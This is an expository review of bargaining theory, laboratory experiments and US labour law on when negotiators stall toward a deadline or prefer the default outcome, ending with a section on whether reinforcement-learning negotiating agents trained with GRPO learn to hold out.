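### Which delays end in the default

Most of these negotiators hold out for better terms because the other side's deadline may come first, an ultimatum may arrive too late to answer, a draw may go their way, or a fairer offer may follow. They end up with the default only by accident, when a message arrives late, a vague deadline comes early, or a confused party refuses the last offer. In Wittbrodt's model and in Simsek and Yildiz's, both sides get zero if the talks fail, so neither could want them to fail.

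A plaintiff that is optimistic about a court ruling may prefer the default to any settlement on offer. For example, it may expect $60,000 from the judge when the defendant will pay no more than $50,000. If this plaintiff prolongs the talks until the trial, it is waiting for the default. It might do the same if its estimate were correct and only the defendant's were wrong.

In *Optimal deadlines for agreements*, Damiano, Li and Suen (2011) studied negotiations in which delay harms the negotiators but can also make them more open about what they know. Under a deadline, they may stop making concessions for a time and give way at the end, or they may stop for good. Extending the deadline helps them if they would have stopped for good, but hurts them if they would have given way at the end.

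## When does a better default lead to fewer deals?

A good default usually gets its owner better terms. It can also sink talks that would otherwise have succeeded, because an owner with less to lose can risk a demand that the other side may refuse. This can happen only when the owner is unsure what the other side would accept. Sandholm and Vulkan's negotiators hid their deadlines from each other. In *Bargaining with Deadlines and Private Information*, by Fuchs and Skrzypacz (2013), both sides know the deadline, but one doesn't know how much the other values the deal.

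In this model a seller makes all the offers, and a buyer can only accept or wait. Only the buyer knows v, how much the item is worth to it. If they reach the deadline without a deal, the seller gets αv and the buyer gets βv. Both know the fractions α and β. All payoffs, including the default, are worth less the later they come.

Suppose an inventor offers a manufacturer a patent licence before a trial. The licence is worth between nothing and $1 million to the manufacturer, with every value equally likely. If α is 0.4 and β is 0.1, a trial would in effect leave the inventor with 40 per cent of that value and the manufacturer with 10 per cent. Legal costs and lost sales would consume the rest. This default is four times as good for the inventor as for the manufacturer, as it was for A and B.

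### The last offer before the trial

If the inventor asks for a price p in the last round, the manufacturer gets v − p by accepting and βv by refusing. It accepts if v(1 − β) is at least p. Let c be the value at which it is indifferent, so that p = (1 − β)c. With v measured in millions of dollars, the inventor's expected payoff is

(1 − β)c(1 − c) + αc²/2

The first part is the price times the chance that the manufacturer pays it. The second is what the inventor can expect from the court if the manufacturer refuses. The inventor does best with

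c = (1 − β) / (2(1 − β) − α)

and manufacturers with values above c accept. If α and β are both zero, c is 0.5 and half of them accept. With α at 0.4 and β at 0.1, c is about 0.64 and only about 36 per cent accept, because the inventor now asks for $579,000 instead of $500,000. These figures, like the others in the patent example, are calculations from the model's payoffs and not measurements of real negotiations.

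The two defaults have different effects. If only the inventor has one, with α at 0.4, acceptance falls from 50 to 37.5 per cent, because the inventor loses less when refused. If only the manufacturer has one, with β at 0.4, acceptance stays at 50 per cent because the inventor compensates by lowering the price to $300,000. Once the inventor has a default, improving the manufacturer's also reduces acceptance. With α at 0.4, raising β from 0.1 to 0.3 reduces it from 36 to 30 per cent.

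A better default can leave the two sides better off overall even if they reach fewer deals. With no default payoffs, they can expect a combined $375,000 from the last round. With α at 0.4 and β at 0.1, they can expect $397,000 despite agreeing less often, because they still receive half the value if they fail to agree. An experimenter who compares only agreement rates under different defaults would miss this gain.

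### Why bargaining earlier earns the seller nothing extra

The inventor doesn't have to make serious offers before the last round. It can ask for $2 million every day until then, which no manufacturer would pay, and then make the offer worked out above. The manufacturer can't prevent this, so the inventor never has to settle for less than this strategy is worth. With the defaults of 0.4 and 0.1, the last round is worth $289,000 to the inventor, or $260,000 at the start if payoffs lose 10 per cent of their value by the deadline.

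Fuchs and Skrzypacz found that a seller who can revise the price very often earns no more than this. A manufacturer with a high value accepts sooner than one with a low value, so a refusal suggests a lower value and gives the inventor a reason to cut the price. A high-value manufacturer foresees the cut and will not pay much more than the later price. In effect the inventor competes with its own future offers, a problem economists call the Coase conjecture.

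If selling early were worth more than waiting, the inventor would want to sell faster, and the manufacturers would hold out for the lower prices this would bring. If selling early were worth less, the inventor would stop selling. The price of each early sale therefore settles at the level that just makes up for not having that manufacturer in the last round, leaving the inventor exactly as well off as if it had waited.

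For evenly spread values, we can work out how many deals each default produces. Let D be the share of its value that a payoff keeps from the start to the deadline. The fraction of manufacturers that have not yet accepted when the inventor makes its last offer is

exp( −(1/D − 1) / ((1 − β)c) )

and a share 1 − c of those accept it. The table gives the results, rounded, when D is 0.9.

| α and β | Deals before the deadline | Deals at the deadline | No deal | Share of all deals made at the deadline |
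|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 20% | 40% | 40% | 67% |
| 0.4 and 0.1 | 17% | 29% | 53% | 63% |
| 0.6 and 0.2 | 16% | 17% | 67% | 51% |

This pattern agrees with the general results of Fuchs and Skrzypacz that worse defaults lead to more deals and that a larger share of those deals come at the deadline. As the default improves in this model, failures replace some of the last-minute deals, so a cluster of such deals is not a sign that one side likes the default.

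In the middle row, if the inventor stalled by making only impossible offers until the last round, 36 per cent of the talks would end in a deal instead of 47 per cent. The inventor's expected payoff would be the same, so an agent trained only to maximise that payoff would have no reason to prefer serious offers, although the manufacturer would. The inventor's payoffs from stalling and from serious offers are exactly equal only in the limit, as the time between offers approaches zero.

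A later deadline can also leave the two sides worse off, while a much later one leaves them better off. With the defaults in the bottom row, if the inventor makes its only offer immediately, the two sides together can expect 87 per cent of what they would get if they always agreed at once. When the deadline is far enough away for payoffs to lose a fifth of their value, this drops to 81 per cent, because some manufacturers sign later than they would have. When payoffs would lose four-fifths of their value, it rises to 94 per cent, because waiting is worth so little to the inventor that it cuts its price at once, and most manufacturers sign early.

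### When a coin toss decides

The inventor and the manufacturer disagree only about money. Damiano and colleagues studied a choice in which the two sides might agree if they could see each other's information. In one of their examples, two firms need a common technical standard. Each firm has developed one and knows whether its own is good. The firms can't pay each other, and if they haven't agreed by the deadline, a coin toss picks the standard.

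Suppose a good standard is worth $8 million to each firm and a weak one $2 million. A firm whose own standard wins gains another $3 million. Each month of talks costs each firm $500,000. At most one standard is good, so a firm with a good one knows that the other is weak, and it never gives way. A firm with a weak standard does not know whether the other standard is good or weak.

If the firms had to decide immediately, a firm with a weak standard would give way if it put the chance that the other's standard was also weak below 50 per cent, and take the coin toss if it put the chance higher. Suppose it puts the chance at 60 per cent when the talks begin. If there is enough time, it gives way at a random moment, at a rate that rises as the talks go on. The longer the other firm holds out, the more likely its standard is to be good.

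These concessions stop at some point before the deadline. Damiano and colleagues call the pause "stalling" if the firm gives way when the deadline arrives, and "deadlock" if it never does. A stalling firm is holding out, while a deadlocked firm is waiting for the default. The table applies their formulas to the two firms.

| Months until the deadline | What a firm with a weak standard does | Effect of allowing more time |
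|---|---|---|
| Less than 0.6 | Holds firm throughout | Harmful |
| 0.6 to 1.3 | May give way early, then stops for good (deadlock) | Helpful |
| 1.3 to 2.8 | May give way early, pauses, then may give way at the deadline | Helpful |
| 2.8 to 5.5 | May give way early, pauses, then gives way at the deadline (stalling) | Harmful |
| More than 5.5 | Gives way before the deadline matters | None |

In the deadlock in the second row, a firm with a good standard has to rely on the coin toss unless the other firm gives way early. A longer deadline leaves more time for early concessions, and this benefit outweighs the cost of the extra delay. In the stalling case, the other firm will give way at the end anyway, so more time mostly adds cost. If the deadline is very short, neither firm gives way early, and a little more time only postpones the coin toss.

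The best deadline for these firms is therefore 2.8 months, the shortest that ensures they adopt a good standard if there is one. The firm with a weak standard may give way during the first 1.3 months. If it doesn't, it holds out for the next 1.5 months and gives way at the deadline. If it starts at 70 per cent instead of 60, the best deadline is 4.6 months. At 80 per cent, it would take so long to change its mind that the firms should toss the coin immediately.

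More generally, the proof shows that if reaching the deadline is worth more to a party than conceding, a period of inactivity always precedes the deadline. The pause can last until its cost equals that difference. A firm that starts at 60 per cent expects $4.7 million from an immediate coin toss and $4.4 million from conceding, so if delay costs $500,000 a month, it will wait at most 0.6 months. All else being equal, a better default or a lower cost of delay makes the pause longer, and for software that cost is very low.

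A harsher default has the opposite effect, as in the patent example. Damiano and colleagues also analysed a version in which both sides pay a penalty if they fail to agree. With a penalty of $500,000 each, a firm at 60 per cent that must decide immediately gives way a third of the time, whereas without the penalty it never does.

Replacing the fixed date with a random one does not help these firms. If the talks can break down at any moment with the same probability, the best rate of breakdown is either zero or so high that a coin toss settles the matter at once. Simsek and Yildiz saw an advantage in vague deadlines because their negotiators were waiting for a moment when they expected to be strong. The firms in this model need a known final date because it makes the weaker side give way. Damiano and colleagues did not study breakdowns that become more likely over time.

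The model requires the firms to keep to their deadline. Once the pause begins, both would rather skip to the end than pay for 1.5 months of silence, and if they expected to skip it, they would behave differently from the start. The coin also favours neither firm, which is a more serious limitation for the question of favourable defaults. The model explains why two parties may both refuse to move, but not what happens when only one likes the default.

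### An alternative that hurts its owner

In the patent example, the inventor makes fewer deals when its default is better, but its expected payoff still rises. Wickelgren explains how a seller's outside option, the right to leave and sell the item on the open market, can lower the seller's payoff.

He starts from a model by Admati and Perry (1987), in which bargainers choose how long to wait before answering and use delay to show how strong their position is. Suppose a buyer values an item at either 100 or 40. If the seller knew which, the two sides would split the gains equally, at a price of 50 or 20. The seller asks for 50. A high-value buyer pays immediately, while a low-value buyer waits before offering 20, to prove that it is not a high-value buyer seeking a lower price.

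The delay has to be long enough to deter imitators. A high-value buyer gains 50 by paying now, or 80 by waiting and paying 20. The wait must reduce payoffs to at most 62.5 per cent of their value, so that the 80 is worth no more than 50. The eventual price of 20 is then worth at most 12.5 to the seller today.

Now suppose the seller has a market buyer who would pay 15. This is less than 20 but more than 12.5, which is what the low-value buyer's offer of 20 is worth after the delay, so the seller would take the 15 instead of waiting. A low-value buyer therefore has to answer sooner, while 20 is still worth at least 15, or 75 per cent of its full value. But at 75 per cent, a high-value buyer can gain 60 by imitating the delay and only 50 by paying at once, so it will no longer always accept the price of 50.

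The seller can't recover this loss by threatening to leave. Wickelgren (2004), in *The Effect of Outside Options on Bargaining Under Asymmetric Information*, points out that a buyer with a last chance to bid will always beat the market price, so the threat is no more credible than A's threat to leave for 40 points. The seller also can't charge the low-value buyer more, because the outside option no longer matters when they trade. He adds that makers of specialised products might pay to make those products less valuable on the open market.

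This result depends on the seller being able to leave at any time. If the default arrived only at the deadline, it would not give the seller a reason to cut short the buyer's delay. The result also depends on the buyer using silence as a signal, so it may not apply to an AI negotiator whose counterpart ignores response times.

### When both sides have secrets

In the patent and market examples, only the buyer has private information. Lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare explain why economists often build models this way. If the side making the offers also has private information, each offer reveals some of it, and the game usually has so many equilibria that it predicts little. Researchers can avoid this problem by asking what any bargaining procedure could achieve, whatever the order of offers.

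van Damme and Lang (2022), in *Two-Person Bargaining when the Disagreement Point is Private Information*, took this approach to secret defaults. Suppose that A's default is worth either 40 or 70 points and B's either 10 or 20. There are 100 points to divide, so a deal is always better than no deal, and both sides know it. They proved that if points are transferable and every combination of defaults is possible, a procedure that always ends in a deal can't give A more on average when its default is 70 than when it is 40.

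The reason is easiest to see when the two sides' defaults are unrelated. If claiming a default of 70 got A better terms at no risk, A would claim it whatever its real default was. A will not take part with a default of 70 unless it expects at least 70 points, so it would also get at least 70 on average when its default is only 40. To treat the two cases differently, the procedure must sometimes end without a deal. A loses less from a failed negotiation when its default is 70, so it can then risk holding out for better terms. Under these conditions, a secret default can improve its owner's terms only if some worthwhile deals are lost.

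If both sides' valuations are secret, a lopsided default can make some failures unavoidable, even when the default is open and fixed and neither side stalls. Segal and Whinston, in *Property Rights and the Efficiency of Bargaining*, contrast two results. In 1983 Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that a buyer and a seller with private values will miss some worthwhile trades under any procedure if the seller keeps the whole item when talks fail. In 1987 Cramton, Gibbons and Klemperer found that two partners can always transfer a jointly owned firm to the one who values it more if their initial shares are not too unequal.

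Making a lopsided default slightly fairer may not help. Segal and Whinston also studied rules that let one party take an item by paying the other a fixed price. A price close to either end of the range of possible values led to worse results than giving one party the item outright.

In *Ideal Default for Resolving Disputes Efficiently*, Anbarci and Celik (2025) argue that the harshest default is not necessarily the best either. Their main example is a divorced couple deciding how much time a child spends with each parent. Each parent has an ideal division that only they know, and likes other divisions less the further they are from it. The parents can trade time for money with an arbitrator's help, but if either refuses arbitration, a default division applies.

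An extreme default can make it harder to bring both parents into arbitration. If the default gives the father all the time with the child, a father who wants exactly that has no reason to give it up, so someone has to compensate him for taking part. Any default is close to some parent's ideal. Anbarci and Celik therefore look for the parents who would be hardest to persuade, and find that the best default is the division that gives those parents the highest combined payoff.

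In one version of the model, a parent's dissatisfaction grows with the square of the distance from the split they want. The best default is then halfway between the average mother's ideal and the average father's, and it is the only default that allows a fully efficient settlement. If mothers on average want the child 70 per cent of the time, and fathers on average want the mother to have the child 50 per cent of the time, the default should give the mother 60 per cent.

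Fuchs and Skrzypacz find that worse defaults produce more deals, but their model makes the default worse in a different way. Lowering α and β hurts the seller and every possible buyer, while moving a custody default hurts some parents and pleases others. Anbarci and Celik set any payment under the default at zero, so their result does not rule out a fine on both parents, which would make refusing arbitration less attractive whatever their ideals. A deliberately harsh default would have to be bad for both sides, or the side that likes it could still wait.

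## Do people stall when a deadline and a default are known?

In most laboratory experiments on deadlines, the default is that neither side gets anything. Many participants still wait until the last few seconds to agree. They must be holding out for a better deal, since the default would give them nothing. Other experiments use unequal defaults, but mainly to study how defaults affect the terms of a deal, and they provide much less evidence about delay. Outside the laboratory, American unions and employers often negotiate under a default that favours one side, such as the old contract staying in force after it expires.

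### Deals in the last seconds

Roth, Murnighan and Schoumaker drew economists' attention to the deadline effect in 1988 with experiments in which people could bargain freely until a fixed time. Many agreements came just before the deadline. Gneezy, Haruvy and Roth (2003), in *Bargaining under a deadline*, note that changes in the design of such experiments affected this clustering much less than the terms of the deals.

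People may reach a deal late as a tactic or because they need the time. To separate the two explanations, Gneezy and his co-authors invented the "reverse ultimatum game". A proposer offers a responder some of 25 tokens, worth five cents each. If the responder refuses, the proposer can either raise the offer by at least one token or end the game, which leaves both with nothing. The proposer must keep at least one token.

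Without a deadline, a proposer who cares only about money should never end the game, because even one token is better than none. The responder should therefore keep refusing until the offer reaches 24 of the 25 tokens. With a deadline, the proposer can wait until there is no time for another offer and then offer one token, which the responder should accept. In theory, adding a deadline moves 23 tokens from the responder to the proposer.

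Ninety-six people played 25 games each, keeping the same role but changing partners. Some had no deadline, while others had three minutes or one minute. The earnings in the table are calculated from the reported averages, with every failed game counted as zero.

| | No deadline | Three minutes | One minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average accepted offer, in tokens | 13.3 | 11.5 | 10.5 |
| Games that ended in agreement | 87% | 80% | 78% |
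| Proposer's average earnings | 10.2 | 10.8 | 11.3 |
| Responder's average earnings | 11.7 | 9.2 | 8.2 |

The deadline helped the proposers, as predicted, but it shifted only two or three tokens to them instead of the predicted 23. More negotiations also failed, which reduced the proposers' gain. A proposer under the one-minute deadline earned about one token more per game than one without a deadline, while the responder lost more than three.

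With one minute to bargain, 87.5 per cent of the agreements came in the last ten seconds. With three minutes, about three-quarters came in the last 20 seconds. The players did not need that long, because 42 per cent of the agreements without a deadline came within the first 40 seconds. Under the three-minute deadline, the final offer came about a minute later on average than with no deadline. Responders usually accepted it within a few seconds, so the proposers were the ones waiting.

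This is good evidence that people delay on purpose, but it is evidence only of holding out, because a proposer who waited too long got nothing.

Some proposers chose to get nothing. In the games without a deadline, responders rejected 128 offers of 13 tokens, and in 25 of these cases the proposer ended the game when they could have offered 14 and kept 11. Perhaps these proposers were angry, or thought that 13 was already fair. Their choice makes it harder to infer preferences from outcomes, since a negotiator can deliberately cause a default even when it loses money by doing so.

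### Learning to wait

Gneezy and colleagues also tried a version in which the proposer could abandon one responder and start again with a second. The abandoned responder got nothing, and the clock kept running. Under a three-minute deadline, the average accepted offer fell from 11.5 tokens to 8.5, even though in theory the second responder should not change the terms, because the proposer would be in the same position with either one.

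It fell further with experience, to 7.1 tokens in the last five games, and agreements came later and later. Players with one responder showed no such trend. People who have an alternative may learn more easily that waiting helps them, although the experimenters did not test this explanation separately.

Having a second responder to turn to did not make deals less likely. Proposers abandoned the first responder in 87 of the 225 games, but all except one game ended in an agreement. The second responder only gave proposers another chance to make a deal, so a default that pays the proposer for making no deal might have a different effect.

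In all these games, the tokens kept their full value until the deadline. In *Deadline Effects in Ultimatum Bargaining*, Güth, Levati and Maciejovsky found that people agreed earlier when the sum being divided shrank over time, and also when the players took turns in the two roles. Both results fit the theory of bargaining with a last round, where even a small loss from delay gives the two sides a reason to settle early.

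### Running out of time by accident

The players in these games hadn't earned their tokens, so they had little to argue about except who should get more. Students at Bilkent University in Turkey also bargained under deadlines, but with more history to draw on. They took a general knowledge quiz, then paired up to play two department heads dividing a salary budget. The company had previously paid the better performer 14,000 points and the other 7,000. The budget had since changed to either 15,000 or 27,000 points, and the pair had to agree on a new division or get nothing. Some pairs had ten minutes and others had 90 seconds.

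Only 4 of 89 pairs failed to agree when they had ten minutes, compared with 22 of 70 (31 per cent) when they had 90 seconds. In a further group with 45 seconds, 38 per cent failed to agree.

The students started about equally far apart under both time limits. The better performers opened by asking for about two-thirds of the budget and the others proposed an even split, so their first demands together exceeded the budget by 17 to 19 per cent. The pairs that agreed also made similar concessions under both limits, and the better performer ended up with 59 or 60 per cent of the budget. Pairs with 90 seconds still made about five offers each, compared with between 11 and 12 for those with ten minutes.

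The most likely explanation is that people under time pressure defended their opening positions about as stubbornly as the others did and ran out of time to back down. We can't be sure, because the comparison of concessions leaves out the pairs that failed. If those were the most stubborn pairs, more time might not have helped them all.

Looking only at pairs that agreed can exaggerate the deadline effect. Among those pairs, 31 per cent agreed in the last five seconds when they had ten minutes, compared with 50 per cent when they had 90 seconds. As a share of all pairs, however, last-second agreements rose only from 29 to 34 per cent, a difference that could be chance. Earlier agreements fell from 66 to 34 per cent of all pairs, and failures took most of their place.

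By contrast, a 1998 meta-analysis by Stuhlmacher, Gillespie and Champagne found that time pressure made people concede more in most experiments. The Turkish students had two competing ideas of a fair division, the old two-to-one ratio and an even split, which may have made conceding harder. The effect of time pressure on failure seemed stronger in pairs whose first offers were far apart, but the evidence for this was weak.

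A third of the pairs of students talked until the deadline and left without a deal. Whatever the reason, none of them could have wanted to fail, because the default paid them nothing. Someone who only watched them negotiate might have suspected that some did.

### How much people make of a better default

To learn whether people seek the default, researchers need to make it worth having. In *How sensitive are bargaining outcomes to changes in disagreement payoffs?*, Anbarci and Feltovich (2013) drew both sides' defaults at random, from 5 to 45 per cent of the sum the players were dividing, and told both players both amounts.

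People responded to changes in either default only about half as much as Nash's rule predicts. According to Anbarci and Feltovich, a simple model in which people also care about what the other player gets can explain this result, but risk aversion does not.

The players may have felt awkward about using defaults they had done nothing to deserve. In *How fully do people exploit their bargaining position?*, Anbarci and Feltovich (2017) therefore had participants earn their defaults. Before each negotiation, 176 participants at the University of Aberdeen spent five minutes converting strings of letters into numbers, and each correct string added 15 pence to their default. One member of each pair had shorter strings, so the defaults usually differed. The pair then divided £10.

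Half of the participants played a "Nash demand game", in which each wrote down a demand without seeing their partner's, and both got their defaults if the demands added up to more than £10. The other half had about two minutes to make and accept offers freely. In roughly a quarter of all pairs, one person had a default above £5, so an even split would have paid that person less than the default.

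The table compares how strongly the agreed terms responded to the two defaults with Nash's prediction, which counts as 100 per cent.

| | Single demands | Free bargaining |
|---|---|---|
| Neither default above half of the total | 25% | 68% |
| One default above half of the total | 72% | 87% |

The last figure is close enough to 100 per cent that the difference could be chance. In the other three cases, people clearly responded too weakly to their defaults. If A and B had defaults of 40 and 10 and responded like the free bargainers in the top row, A would get about 60 points instead of 65. With single demands, A would get about 54.

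Anbarci and Feltovich attribute most of the shortfall to players' tendency to settle on an even split. In free bargaining, 42 per cent of agreements were exactly 50–50 when neither default was above half, compared with only 8 per cent when one default was. A player who can't be sure what the other will accept has good reason to choose an obvious number, and this uncertainty is greater when each side makes only one demand. When an even split would leave one player worse off than no deal, the pair needs another rule, and dividing the remaining gain equally is an obvious one.

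The appeal of the even split explains this pattern better than the outside option principle, which holds that an alternative is irrelevant when it is worth less than the player would get anyway. That principle could apply to the free bargainers, who could press a button to end the talks and collect their defaults at once, but quitting only brought forward a payoff that would have arrived within two minutes. The players with single demands had no such button, yet their response to the defaults rose even more sharply when one default passed the halfway mark.

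It is less certain how much the work mattered, because the experiment had no group with unearned defaults. Anbarci and Feltovich mention a separate experiment by Feltovich that compared the two, in which people made slightly more use of defaults they had earned than of ones they had received by chance.

### Did anyone wait for the default?

In the free bargaining at Aberdeen, 20 per cent of the negotiations ended without an agreement. The two defaults always added up to less than £10, so a deal could always have made both people better off. On average, the better default was worth £4.30 and the other £2.60, so a typical failure wasted about £3.

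Among the people who failed to agree, 66 per cent had made no proposal in the last 30 seconds, and 81 per cent had made none in the last 15. Anbarci and Feltovich cite these figures to show that lack of time was not the main problem. The figures may also be the closest these experiments come to showing people waiting for a default, because someone still trying to get a deal would normally make another offer before time runs out.

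The silence could have other explanations, however. Some of these people may have been holding out, waiting for the other side to accept a final offer they had made a minute earlier. Others may have concluded that the other side would never concede and seen no point in repeating themselves. Offers stayed open until the end of the talks, so nobody had to repeat one to keep it available. Someone who wanted only the default could also press the button and leave, so a person who stayed to the end probably had some hope of a deal or did not mind losing a minute.

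Comparing large and small defaults would help separate these possibilities. If people wait for the default, those with £6 to fall back on should fall silent more often than those with £3 and refuse more offers that would have left them better off. The 20 per cent failure rate covers both kinds of pair, so it does not show whether the people with the best defaults caused most of the failures.

Some older experiments found that people gave up a favourable default instead of waiting for it. Anbarci and Feltovich describe one by Hoffman and Spitzer (1982), in which pairs bargained face to face. Without a deal, one person could expect roughly 80 per cent of the total and the other little or nothing. A substantial number of pairs still split the total equally, so the person with the better default gave up about 30 per cent of the total, which they could have kept by refusing a deal.

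Hoffman and Spitzer (1985) tried to remove people's reluctance to use a better bargaining position by having some participants win it in a game of skill and telling them that it was acceptable to do so. Even then, the favoured person received less on average than the default would have given them. These participants sat opposite each other and had to sign a record of their agreement together, which makes it hard to take nearly everything. The participants at Aberdeen, who bargained anonymously by computer, rarely agreed to an even split that cost one of them money.

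People in a laboratory also have little to think about except the person across the table. A company's negotiator has an employer who wants the better result, which may make it easier to insist on a favourable default. Hoffman and Spitzer's results are therefore not a good reason to expect professional negotiators to be equally generous.

### Alternatives that people can take at once

Experiments with outside options test more cleanly whether people understand the value of an alternative, though they do not test whether people stall. In *An Outside Option Experiment*, by Binmore, Shaked and Sutton, the outside option principle predicted the results better than Nash's formula with the alternative as the default.

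Kahn and Murnighan (1993) found less support for the theory in *A General Experiment on Bargaining in Demand Games with Outside Options*. They varied five features of the bargaining at once, including the size of one player's alternative, the cost of delay, and the chance that the talks would break down. This produced 32 versions of the game and 16 different predictions. The results contradicted most of these predictions, and the outcomes were often wasteful.

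The players' behaviour changed in the direction the theory predicted. Anbarci and Feltovich report that the change was between 48 and 88 per cent of the predicted size, depending on the player and on whether it is measured by opening demands or final payoffs. Players without an outside option asked for more than predicted, and those with one seemed to expect this.

The two experiments can be reconciled because they tested different things. Binmore, Shaked and Sutton asked which of two theories came closer to the results, whereas Kahn and Murnighan asked whether the exact numbers were right. A theory can be the closer of the two and still predict the wrong numbers. The more useful result for the question of stalling is that a player without an alternative may overestimate what it can get. Its opponent must then accept a poor deal or leave, and if the rules do not allow leaving, the opponent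 can avoid the poor deal only by waiting for the deadline.

### Contracts that continue after they expire

Outside the laboratory, the default is often valuable to one side, such as a plaintiff who expects to win in court. Gneezy and colleagues cite a 1983 study by Williams, who found that 70 per cent of the civil cases in one sample settled in the last 30 days before trial, and 13 per cent on the day of the trial.

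These figures show a strong deadline effect, but they describe people who eventually chose a settlement over a verdict. Any litigants who stalled until the verdict are in the other cases, grouped with those who settled early and those who went to trial because both sides were too optimistic.

Labour contracts are more informative, because in a "holdout" the two sides may have to operate under the default, the expired contract, for months. The name can mislead, because a union or employer in a holdout may be holding out for a better contract, may prefer the old one to any likely replacement, or may just be negotiating slowly.

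Contract expiry dates also produce a rush of agreements. *Determinants of US Labor Disputes* attributes this deadline effect to an implicit understanding. While a contract is in force, both sides cooperate to protect their reputations. After it expires, the union is free to use its strongest threat, and it has no reason to wait, since waiting would only postpone what it hopes to gain. An employer that signs on the last day is therefore avoiding that threat. A cluster of agreements at expiry suggests that both sides wanted to escape the default, but it gives no information about negotiators who let the date pass.

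Either side can gain from a holdout, depending on how the old contract's terms compare with those of a likely new one. Suppose the expired contract pays $20 an hour, but wages elsewhere have risen and a new contract would probably pay $23. The employer saves $3 for every hour worked while the old contract continues. If business has been bad and a new contract would probably cut the wage to $18, the workers gain $2 an hour from delay.

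In *Strikes and Holdouts in Wage Bargaining* (1992), Cramton and Tracy let the union choose between a strike and a holdout, whereas earlier economists had treated every labour dispute as a strike. They found that strikes become more likely when real wages fall and when unemployment falls. When unemployment is low, other employers probably have to pay more to attract staff, which makes the old wage look poor. Strikers should also find temporary work more easily.

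The union can end a default that no longer favours it by going on strike. This limits how long an employer can profit from old wages, because the more the employer saves, the more likely the union is to strike. The holdouts that remain should tend to be those in which the union can tolerate the old terms, though this does not show that unions prolong them on purpose.

Cramton and Tracy explain delay by the union's uncertainty about how much the employer can afford to pay. In their model, an employer that can't afford much proves it by enduring a long dispute, much as Admati and Perry's low-value buyer does by waiting. The employer delays to get a cheaper new contract and may sign as soon as the union believes it can't pay more, so this explanation doesn't depend on anyone preferring the old contract.

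To show that a party was waiting for the default, we would need to see it reject terms better for it than any new contract it could realistically expect, or prolong the talks when the old terms became more valuable to it. Even the second test is not simple to apply to employers. If inflation makes the old wage cheaper, an employer has more reason to delay, but some of the longest delays will be missing from the record of holdouts because the union went on strike.

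### When an employer may impose its final offer

American law can also replace the old contract with a default written by the employer. Under the National Labor Relations Act, which covers most private employers, an employer must generally keep existing wages and conditions in place while it negotiates with a union. The Supreme Court held in *NLRB v. Katz* (1962) that an employer breaks its duty to bargain if it changes terms under negotiation before the talks reach an impasse, a genuine deadlock. After an impasse, the employer may put its final offer into effect without the union's consent.

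Suppose the old wage is $30 an hour, the union asks for $33 and the employer offers $28. While the talks continue, the wage stays at $30. If the two sides reach an impasse, the employer can lower it to $28. The union therefore has a reason to prolong the talks, and the employer has a reason to let them fail. The union can still strike, and without that threat the employer would have little reason to agree to a compromise such as $29.

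An employer's last proposal is then both an offer and the default if the union refuses. The employer can't impose terms that it never proposed to the union, but it chooses what to propose. If it wants a deal, it should propose something the union could accept, but if it prefers the default, it should propose the terms it wants and expect a refusal.

This default has no fixed date. If the union complains, the National Labor Relations Board, the federal agency that enforces the law, decides whether the talks had reached an impasse. It considers how the bargaining went, whether both sides acted in good faith, how long they talked, how important the disputed issues were, and whether both sides thought they were deadlocked. Long talks make an impasse more plausible, so an employer can benefit from attending many meetings that it expects to produce no agreement.

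A union that likes the old contract has the opposite incentive. It can try to postpone an impasse by making a series of small concessions or by being hard to reach for meetings. The Board has limited the second tactic by allowing an employer to act without waiting for an impasse if the union continually avoids or delays bargaining while the employer makes a serious effort to negotiate.

A corresponding rule bars employers from "surface bargaining", which means negotiating with no intention of reaching an agreement. If surface bargaining leads to an impasse, the impasse doesn't count as genuine and the employer may not impose its offer. Firm bargaining is still lawful, because the Act's duty to bargain does not require either side to accept a proposal or make a concession. An employer may insist on $28 for as long as it sincerely wants a contract at that figure.

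The difference is the employer's intent, which the Board has to infer from the employer's conduct as a whole. Suspicious conduct includes repeatedly cancelling meetings, sending negotiators who have no authority to agree, withdrawing terms both sides had accepted, and making proposals that no union could be expected to sign. An employer may do one of these things for an innocent reason, so the Board looks for a pattern.

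A researcher who wants to know why A and B talked for ten rounds needs the same sort of evidence. It would help to know whether A ever improved an offer, went back on a concession, or asked for something B was bound to refuse.

Cases of surface bargaining are probably the best field evidence that some negotiators seek the default, because someone has examined the talks in detail and made a finding about the negotiators' aim. The cases can't show how common this is, because the Board sees only the disputes people bring to it, and a skilled staller may go unnoticed, as the experiment by Glozman and his co-authors suggested.

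The National Labor Relations Board can order an employer to resume bargaining in good faith, but the Supreme Court held in *H.K. Porter Co. v. NLRB* (1970) that it can't make either side accept a particular contract term. An employer that prefers the old contract to any new one may not mind being ordered to keep negotiating.

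## Do agents trained by reinforcement learning learn to wait?

We can examine the reward used to train a reinforcement learning agent and work out whether waiting would have increased it, whereas the National Labor Relations Board has to infer an employer's aims from its conduct. In four experiments from 2026, none of the agents had a favourable default to wait for, because they scored nothing or lost points when time ran out. Waiting helped them mainly as a way of getting a better deal. Some learned to refuse offers for longer, and one went through a period of deadlock.

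### When holding out pays

Suppose an agent can accept an offer worth 0.5 now or hold out for a deal worth 0.7, which it will get with probability q. Otherwise the talks fail and it receives the no-deal reward, d. Holding out is worth 0.7q + d(1 − q) on average, so it beats accepting when

q > (0.5 − d) / (0.7 − d)

The table shows how likely the better deal must be, first when payoffs keep their full value during the delay and then when all payoffs, including the no-deal reward, lose 10 per cent.

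| No-deal reward | Chance needed if delay is free | Chance needed if delay costs 10% |
|---|---|---|
| −0.3 | 80% | 86% |
| 0 | 71% | 79% |
| 0.4 | 33% | 52% |
| 0.5 | Any chance at all | 28% |

Above 0.5, the agent should refuse the current offer even if no better one is coming. Above 0.7, it should refuse the better deal too, which means it is now waiting for the default rather than holding out for a better offer.

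A new agent doesn't know q and has to learn by trial what happens when it refuses. Three of the four experiments trained agents with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) or a close variant. The agent plays the same negotiation several times, and training then raises the probability of the moves it made in attempts that earned more than the group's average and lowers the probability of the moves it made in the others.

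Suppose the agent plays a negotiation eight times. It accepts 0.5 in four attempts and holds out in the other four, getting 0.7 twice and no deal twice. If the reward for no deal is zero, holding out averages 0.35, and training moves the agent towards accepting. If the reward for no deal is 0.4, holding out averages 0.55, and training moves the agent towards holding out, even if nobody has told it that its default is good.

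If all eight attempts end with the same reward, however, the agent learns nothing from them. An agent that always settles by round five never discovers what happens after round ten. Raising the no-deal reward from zero to 0.9 would have no effect until the agent happened to let some talks fail.

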